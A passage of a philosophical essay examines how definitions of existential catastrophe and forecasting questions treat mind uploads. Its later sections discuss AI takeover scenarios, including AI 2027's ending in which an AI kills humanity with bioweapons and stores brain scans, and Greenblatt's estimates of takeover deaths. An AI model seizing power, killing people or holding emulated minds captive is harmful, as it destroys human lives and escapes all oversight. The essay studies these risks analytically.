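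Under his scheme, a future of uploads could even count as an existential catastrophe because the uploads remain too much like present humans. Suppose the emulations in case 1, where everyone uploads, run at ordinary speed under an authority that permanently bans every enhancement. They would live much longer than we do but be no cleverer, so their world might be a crunch.

Case 1 could also resemble a bang. Bostrom briefly considers the possibility that humanity chooses to die together. He calls this extremely unlikely and treats it as an existential disaster only if the choice is a mistake. If everyone uploads expecting to wake up, but the emulations feel nothing, people will have made a very similar mistake, though none of them meant to die. The definition doesn't clearly cover this case, because the phrase "intelligent life" doesn't mention consciousness.

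### Does the future have to include us?

Most of these verdicts do not depend on whether any particular person lives to see the future. In an aside, Bostrom considers a view on which they would. Many people now alive very much want not to die, so perhaps a posthuman world is desirable in large part because it contains as many of them as possible.

On that view, the verdict on case 1 depends on whether people survive destructive scanning. If they do, case 1 is better than almost any other future, because it preserves nearly everyone. If they don't, it is a shriek, however well the emulations live.

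But this standard also makes many other futures shrieks. Without a breakthrough in life extension or widespread use of cryonics, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world in eighty years would come too late for almost everyone alive today. Bostrom adds that the 150,000 deaths a day when he was writing would already be part of a potentially existential disaster. If someone had applied the same standard in 1850, the catastrophe would be complete by now, since everyone alive then has died. The standard is therefore a poor definition of humanity's survival, though it is a reasonable statement of what many living people hope for. Bostrom leaves the question open.

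### From posthumanity to technological maturity

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012, published in Global Policy in 2013) revises the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens "premature extinction" or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for "desirable future development". "Premature" is a useful addition because extinction will happen eventually in any case.

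Technological maturity replaces posthumanity as the goal. A mature civilization has close to the greatest achievable economic productivity and control over nature. This goal is less controversial because people could have the technology to become posthuman and decide not to use it.

"Humanity" now explicitly means Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom's reason, quoted in MichaelA's *Existential risks are not just about humanity* (2020), is that nothing suggests the biological idea of a species corresponds to what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that needn't be a catastrophe. Oddly, this means none of cases 1 to 5 counts as "human extinction", although biological humans have died out in four of them.

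Digital minds are central to the potential that Bostrom has in mind. He estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience for emulated human brains. The second figure is larger by a factor of

10⁵⁴ / 10³⁴ = 10²⁰,

or a hundred billion billion. Both figures rest on guesses about future technology, and the larger one is worth nothing if emulations aren't conscious. But Bostrom also assumes, for simplicity, that good lives add up and that it doesn't matter when people live them. If a year of emulated life is as good as a year of ours, a civilization that never created digital minds would miss nearly all the value available to it.

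In case 4, generations of edits have turned the emulations into better workers. The revised scheme could classify the same workers in two ways, depending on timing. If the emulations reach technological maturity with good prospects and competition then strips away what we value, the result is subsequent ruination. It is a flawed realization if that loss happens before they reach maturity.

### Ord's moral agents

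In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. He adds that if we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", he wants the term "humanity" to include them.

An emulation that could follow a moral argument and change its behaviour would seem to qualify, and so might the brain-derived AI in case 5. Ord's wording requires only that we give rise to these agents, so they don't have to inherit anyone's memories or even have a human psychology. This test is looser than the one that seemed best for deciding who belongs to the human lineage, which required both causal descent and shared psychology.

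Edited workers are harder to classify. The contented accountant might still see that it would be wrong to help her employer defraud a client. If she could also refuse, she would still be a moral agent, despite having lost most of her other interests. An edit that made her unable to question any instruction would be much worse by Ord's standard, because she could no longer push the world towards what is right. Philosophers would also dispute whether an emulation without consciousness was a moral agent, even if it could argue about ethics.

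MichaelA thinks Ord's definition is about humanity and its descendants, and prefers this to Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life". If we died out and another intelligent species evolved here millions of years later, it would fit Bostrom's phrase even though it wouldn't be descended from us.

### Greaves and expected value

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves first considers the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and rejects it. She argues that if another species took our place, this needn't be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if that species had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

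On the version that includes the word "sentient", humanity would be extinct if everyone uploaded and the emulations felt nothing, even though they would still be intelligent. Greaves adds that even replacement by non-sentient successors might not be a catastrophe if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

Extinction is still too narrow for her purposes, because a permanent global dictatorship could be about as bad. On her preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Leaving aside the requirement of permanence, an event C qualifies if

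E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)].

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future, X is immediate, painless extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests that α could be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

For case 1, suppose the future is worth 100 if people stay biological, 120 if everyone becomes a conscious upload, and 0 if the uploads feel nothing, the same as extinction. If there is a 20% chance that they feel nothing, mass uploading has an expected value of 0.8 × 120 = 96, which is 4% less than if people stay biological. That loss is too small to make mass uploading an existential catastrophe, even though there is a 20% chance that it leaves the future worthless. It would count as one only if the chance that the uploads feel nothing exceeded about 58% with α at 50%, or about 92% with α at 90%.

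Whether mass uploading counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how we describe the event. The event loses 4 points out of 100 if we describe it as "everyone uploads", but all 100 if we describe it as "emulations that feel nothing replace everyone". Greaves mentions an alternative definition based on how things actually turn out, under which mass uploading has a 20% chance of being a catastrophe. This is closer to how most people would put it.

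Suppose the biological humans in case 2, who live at the margin of an economy run by copies, eventually prove that the copies feel nothing. The proof would be terrible news, but the catastrophe would have happened earlier. Greaves gets this right by asking what an event would cause rather than what it would be evidence of.

She also shows why "potential" can't mean the best future that is still possible. In her example, a global dictatorship has seized power and there is a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best future remains possible, but a catastrophe has still happened. Greaves concludes that potential should be understood as expected value. Case 4 would be similar if an archive still held scans of the original people and there were a 1% chance that anybody would restore them. The archive would be worth protecting, but it wouldn't undo most of the loss.

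### Extinction with and without successors

Other definitions classify extinctions without depending on how bad they are. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed separating human extinction from total extinction. He defines human extinction as the end of the human lineage, in which he includes descendant species, posthumans and human uploads. Total extinction happens when no intelligent life from Earth is left. An AI that killed everybody and built its own civilization would cause human extinction but not total extinction.

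On the natural reading of MacAskill's definition, a single running upload is enough to prevent human extinction, just as a single surviving human would be, regardless of how the upload lives. MacAskill mentions *Homo sapiens* and the wider lineage as alternatives, but if only the species had to die out, there would be no reason to list uploads. Brain-derived AI is a harder case, because it isn't an upload and may not be a descendant either.

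Émile Torres distinguishes kinds of extinction more finely. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* has disappeared forever. Final extinction means it has also left no successors. In normative extinction, successors exist but lack something we think they ought to have, such as consciousness. Two people could therefore agree that case 1 is a terminal extinction but not a final one, and still disagree about whether to regret it.

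### The definitions applied

The verdicts in the table apply if the emulations are conscious. A dagger (†) marks a verdict inferred from a definition that doesn't address the case or is unclear about it.

| Definition | Case 1: everyone uploads | Case 2: copies run the economy, humans at the margin | Case 3: copies only | Case 4: copies edited for work | Case 5: brain-derived AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
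| End of *Homo sapiens* (Torres's terminal extinction) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2002 | No† | Nearly the same as case 3† | Shriek, if a few clans' wishes shut out everything else† | Whimper, if little of what we value remains | Depends on how the successors live† |
| Bostrom, 2013 | No† | Nearly the same as case 3† | Flawed realization, on the same condition† | Flawed realization or subsequent ruination, if little of value remains† | Depends on how the successors live† |
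| Ord, 2020 | No† | Nearly the same as case 3† | No, unless most potential is gone† | Yes, if the edits destroy moral agency† | No, if the successors are moral agents and keep their potential† |
| Greaves, 2023 | No, if expected value holds up† | Nearly the same as case 3† | No, if expected value holds up† | Yes, if most expected value is permanently lost† | No, if the successors are sentient and live well† |
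| MacAskill's human extinction, 2025 | No | No | No | No† | Unclear† |
| Torres's final extinction | No† | No | No† | No† | No† |
| Torres's normative extinction | No† | No | No† | Yes, if the workers lack something essential† | Yes, on the same condition† |

Whether definitions based on potential or value accept uploads depends on what the future contains. To apply them, we would need to know whether anyone was conscious and, in case 4, what the edits removed. A definition based on the species always excludes uploads, and a biologist could apply it by counting organisms. MacAskill's definition also works by counting, but it includes uploads in the count.

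Cases 2 and 3 differ most under the species definition but hardly at all under the value-based definitions. The same copies run the same economy in both cases, and a small biological population adds little to the total value of trillions of minds. That population might still matter indirectly, for example if it preserved languages and ideas that the copies could later take up.

Apart from Bostrom's aside, no row depends on whether destructive scanning kills people. If it does, eight billion people die in case 1, which would be one of the worst events in history. Bostrom would call this crushing in severity, but the deaths alone would not make it an existential catastrophe, because that must also blight all or nearly all future generations, and later generations of emulations could be fine.

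### Is staying human a catastrophe?

Critics say that the broad definitions contain an unstated preference for posthuman futures. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom makes such futures obligatory, and expresses astonishment that "merely remaining human would be a kind of existential threat". The chapter argues that there are ways to develop other than through technology, such as giving everyone a really good education in art and the environment, which it says nobody has yet tried.

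A billion people could live peacefully on Earth for the billion years that it may remain habitable, ending poverty and curing most diseases but never uploading or enhancing themselves. Bostrom estimates that this would allow about 10¹⁶ human lives. Under his 2002 scheme, this future would be a crunch if something permanently prevented these people from becoming posthuman, while case 1, which has no biological humans, could avoid being classified as an existential catastrophe. Many reasonable people would consider case 1 the worse future.

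A defender can reply that declining to use an opportunity doesn't destroy it. As long as later generations could change their minds, their potential is intact. This answers the claim that staying human for now is a disaster, but it doesn't cover the case where every generation freely makes the same choice. The 2013 scheme counts a humanity that "never reaches technological maturity" as permanently stagnant, whether or not anyone prevented it from getting there. So the criticism holds for Bostrom's classes, but less so for definitions that require the destruction of potential.

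The charge that the preference is hidden is weaker, because Bostrom admits that we can't identify shrieks until we know what is desirable, and his later paper lists its assumptions about value. The labels are more misleading than the arguments. Someone who hears that the risk of "human extinction" is low will probably not realize that Bostrom doesn't count a world of uploads with no living human bodies as extinction.

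Most of the criticism doesn't apply to Greaves's definition, because anyone can supply their own account of value. She allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe. If you thought that 60% of the future's value depended on there being biological humans, case 3 would be an existential catastrophe with α set at 50%, even if every copy were happy.

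*Endgame Philosophy* also criticizes Bostrom's treatment of genocide as a "local" risk, arguing that genocide limits humanity's potential because it permanently removes some ways of being human. This is a good objection to the way he might treat case 3, where more than 6,000 languages could lose their last speakers. A definition that only adds up happy lives need not count that loss, since the remaining copies could be content without those languages.

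### Is harmless change an extinction?

Defenders of the broad definitions answer that the narrow ones count harmless change as an existential catastrophe. Suppose our descendants evolve slowly for half a million years, until they could no longer have children with people like us. Every parent in that time recognizes and loves their children, and nobody can say in which century *Homo sapiens* ended, though a biologist might still say that it had. Bostrom and Greaves both think, plausibly, that this alone would be no cause for concern.

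The example shows that the end of the species isn't always a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that uploading is harmless, since case 1 needn't involve births or overlapping generations. One could therefore define humanity as *Homo sapiens* and whatever organisms descend from it by reproduction, which would include our remote descendants but exclude uploads. This definition doesn't treat slow evolution as a catastrophe, but its defenders would have to explain why reproduction matters so much, and the child grown from a laboratory-built genome would remain an awkward case.

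A worse problem with narrow definitions is that they can fail to count a disaster as an existential catastrophe. If emulations that felt nothing ran the world and kept a thousand biological humans in an enclosure with no prospect of release, the species would still have survived.

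## How do AI scenarios and forecasting questions count uploads?

In Hanson's scenario of an economy of copied workers and Bostrom's scenario of a takeover by a self-improving upload, emulations arrive before any other machine can match a human mind. Most forecasters now expect AI to reach that level first. An AI might then decide whether anyone uploads, and who. We therefore have to ask what an AI would do with human minds, as well as whether emulations would replace us.

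### Which comes first

The old argument for expecting emulation first was that hardware keeps improving while good software stays hard to write. O'Callahan (2013) pointed out in a blog post that moving existing software to a new machine is a shortcut. On this view, the mind is software that has already evolved, and engineers only have to copy it.

AI developers avoided the difficulty by training large networks on data, and these networks have improved much faster than brain emulation has. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave mind uploading a 1% chance of coming before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. They also gave a 1% chance that the answer to *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024) would be yes.

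Fewer than a hundred people answered each question, and five years is a short time. AI that could do its own science might make scanning practical later, but by then AI would already be more capable than the people being uploaded.

### Emulation as a safety strategy

Some researchers hoped to develop emulation before AGI. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, argue that emulations would be a safer starting point than AI built from scratch because they would already have human values. Human values aren't wholly reassuring, a point they illustrate in the talk with a picture of marching soldiers. A world of emulations would also soon change, since emulated researchers could design AGI faster than we can. Proponents hope those researchers would have time to do it carefully.

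Salamon and Shulman illustrate this with the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and ran emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, those researchers would have 4,000 years to work on safety. Computers would also seem 1,000 times slower to them, so they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing. But the lead would help only if the leader used it for safety work, and Salamon and Shulman leave open whether anyone could make emulation come first. Better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation.

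In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Computers have become far more powerful since then, so that advantage has shrunk. Their argument about computer security holds up better. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing time from thieves, and that open development would then make it safer still. If computers can't be secured, openness might be more dangerous.

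Researchers haven't abandoned the idea. Foresight Institute's *2024 WBE Workshop report* (2024) has a section on pathways to aligning AGI, which means getting it to do what people intend. But Asimov Press' essay is by someone who took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI and is now less certain that it would help, given how fast AI is developing. The essay predicts a human emulation in the next few decades. If AGI arrives first, emulated researchers won't be there to design it carefully. Brain research might still teach AI developers something about human values.

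### The brain scans in *AI 2027*

In case 6, a hostile AI kills everyone and keeps scans of their brains. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and Lifland, has a similar outcome in one of its two endings. An American company allows an AI with its own goals to design its successor, which later makes a deal with its Chinese rival. Consensus-1, a joint system that people believe will look after them, then replaces both. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store copies "for future study or revival".

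The main text treats this as the end of humanity. It calls the scans and some stored genomes the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era" and says that Earth-born civilization has a glorious future, "but not with us". However, Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a footnote about the scans, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably."

The footnote is right only if the scans are good enough. Most of the victims die within hours, and a brain without oxygen soon becomes hard to preserve, so robots would have to reach billions of people very quickly or use methods much better than ours.

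The AI's reason for wanting the scans also matters. Asimov Press cites an estimate that images of one mouse brain would fill about 500 petabytes, or half a billion gigabytes. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times larger, so its images would fill about 1.5 million petabytes. A list of its 10¹⁴ synapses, at ten bytes each, would fit in one petabyte. An AI interested only in how human brains are wired might keep the list and delete the images, which contain details needed to bring the person back.

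### Why an AI might keep data and not bodies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, roughly, that a superhuman AI with goals unlike ours would have no reason to spare us and would have other uses for the resources we live on. This is a stronger argument that the AI would destroy our bodies than that it would delete scans of our brains, because it could kill everyone for their land and still keep the scans, which take up little room.

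Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that it is implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually use. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Even a very weak motive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare people. It might care about them slightly, or expect others, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85% chance of at least a weak motive, and a 20% chance that a weak motive wouldn't be enough to save people from the AI's industrial expansion. Together, these guesses give about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough to save people from the expansion.

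He acknowledges that these are rough guesses. One reader replied to the post that there was at most a 10–15% chance an AI would care even a little. If an AI did take over with some trace of a human-related goal, this reader would expect it to run crude simulated humans who praised its work all day. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back. If he is right about resistance, an AI would have another reason to prefer scans, because stored scans can't fight.

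Overall, Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and that about 35% of people would die in the remaining cases. The expected share of people killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

This figure depends on how he counts uploads. If an AI uploads someone, he counts her as dead unless she consents or would accept it on reflection. She might not accept it because of what happens to her afterwards, for example. He also counts people as dead if an AI drastically changes their preferences without their informed consent, so he may count the contented accountant, whose employer rewired her to love her job, as dead from the day of the edit.

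This is a reasonable way to count bad outcomes but an odd definition of death. If scanning kills people, it also kills those who are happy to be scanned, and if they survive it, someone who hates being an emulation is still alive, even if miserable. Suppose a third of the people Greenblatt expects to live would survive only as uploads. Someone who thinks scanning is fatal would then put the expected deaths at about two-thirds, even if they agreed with Greenblatt about everything the AI would do.

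### Stored, captive and free

An AI that had everyone's scans could leave them in storage, run them as captives or set them free.

Stored scans give humanity a chance of coming back, but until they are run, nobody is living in them and humanity has no power. On a psychological view of identity, people survive if the AI eventually revives them, even after a million years, but not if it deletes their scans. Whether the victims of 2030 are dead may therefore depend on what the AI does much later. A forecaster who has to answer by a fixed date can't wait to find out, so it seems right to count people as dead while nobody is running their scans.

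An AI might run scans in captivity to learn how people think. For example, it could question an emulated physicist, reset her to the same saved state and question her again, a thousand times. If she is conscious, the human lineage continues. But she can't leave or refuse, and she can't die unless the AI lets her. In this version of case 6, humanity has survived but is completely disempowered, and extinction might have been better.

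Finally, the AI might revive everyone and let them run their own affairs. The result would look much like case 1, except that it began with mass murder. But the emulations might be less free than they seemed. In *AI 2027*, people live in luxury in 2029, knowing that the AIs could overpower them, and are dead within a year. An emulated city would be in the same position if the AI could switch it off. Its citizens would have survived, but they would remain disempowered until they could defend their own hardware or had a real share in controlling it. Greenblatt's definition of takeover similarly excludes outcomes where emulated minds hold an appreciable share of the power.

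### What forecasting questions count as extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 forecasters in 2022 how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Hadshar reports that the median answer for 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have good records on short-range questions. The wording doesn't mention uploads. In case 1, the population is eight billion, far above the threshold, if emulations count towards it, and zero if they don't.

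Whether forecasters counted uploads as survivors could matter even if universal uploading is very unlikely. If a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate left out a 0.1% chance that AI would lead everyone to upload, including it would raise the estimate by about a quarter. For distant dates, the scoring rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's answers, so they had little reason to look for ambiguities that others had missed.

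A follow-up survey asked about "human extinction" by 2100 and by 2200, assuming AGI had arrived by 2070, but didn't define extinction. The median forecast for 2200 was 3% among superforecasters and 7% among experts. The missing definition is a bigger problem for the 2200 forecasts, because uploads are more likely to matter by then than by 2100.

The answer format can also make such small estimates unreliable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the tournament's median estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million.

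About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). A smaller group gave 2% on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which covers a much shorter period. Neither title specifies who counts as human.

A question on Manifold, a prediction market, asks whether humans will be extinct on 1 January 2030. It takes its definition of "human" from Metaculus, apparently from the question about 2100, and that definition explicitly excludes emulations. To count as human, a creature must be biological, and must either descend from the humans of about 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births or be able to have viable offspring with them. In the discussion below the question, one participant confirms that it would resolve as extinction if everyone had uploaded. People who bet on extinction could collect their winnings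 in case 1 if the market was still running, but ordinary extinction would leave nobody to collect them.

Suppose that, before 2030, an AI that has taken power offers everyone a scan and honestly explains the risks, and everyone freely accepts (case 1). This counts as extinction on Manifold because no biological humans are left, but not by Greenblatt's definition, because nobody has died.

| Question or estimate | What it says about uploads | Case 1, if an AI offers and everyone accepts | Case 6, if the AI only stores the scans |
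|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, by 2030 | They aren't human | Extinction | Extinction |
| Persuasion Tournament | Nothing | Extinction only if emulations don't count as population | Extinction, unless stored scans count as population |
| Tournament follow-up | Nothing | Depends on the forecaster | Probably extinction |
| Greenblatt's estimate | Uploads that people accept aren't deaths | No extinction | Extinction, unless some victims would accept being scanned |

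Manifold's definition of "human" is clear but can still give strange results. The ending of *AI 2027* includes bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in offices all day and excitedly approve of whatever the AI does. Dogs can breed with wolves, so if the comparison holds that far, these creatures could have had children with the humans of 2000. Manifold's definition would then count them as human, and humanity would not be extinct, though the same definition would exclude a perfect emulation of a person.

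The two thresholds also differ on biological survivors. If an AI left only a thousand people alive, that would count as extinction under the tournament's threshold but not under Manifold's, because one living human is enough to rule out extinction there.

### Extinction or disempowerment

Surveys often ask about extinction and disempowerment together. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Most of them work on such risks, so they are probably more worried than other experts.

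Their comments show that they weren't all answering the same question. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans like us were gone. Another excluded futures in which we deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of our values. A third person put the chance of extinction alone below 10%, but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

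The median therefore doesn't show how likely respondents think it is that emulations will replace us, or whether they would regret it. Suppose two respondents agree that there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, a 15% chance that emulations replace biological humans and run the world, and a 75% chance that biological humans stay in charge. The one who counts emulations as human answers 10%, and the one who doesn't answers 25%. Case 2 is just as ambiguous. Biological humans are alive but powerless while copies of human minds run the economy, so humanity is either permanently disempowered or more powerful than ever, depending on whether the copies count as human.

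*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, combined even more outcomes in one question. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group gave a median 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The groups were much closer when asked whether AI would cause a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being or extinction within the next thousand years. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

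A thousand years is long enough for uploading to be developed, so case 1 could be either the largest fall in population ever or no fall at all, depending on whether uploads count. The measure of well-being has a different problem because it relies on what people say about their own lives. If emulations count, a world full of emulated workers who say they are content would score very well.
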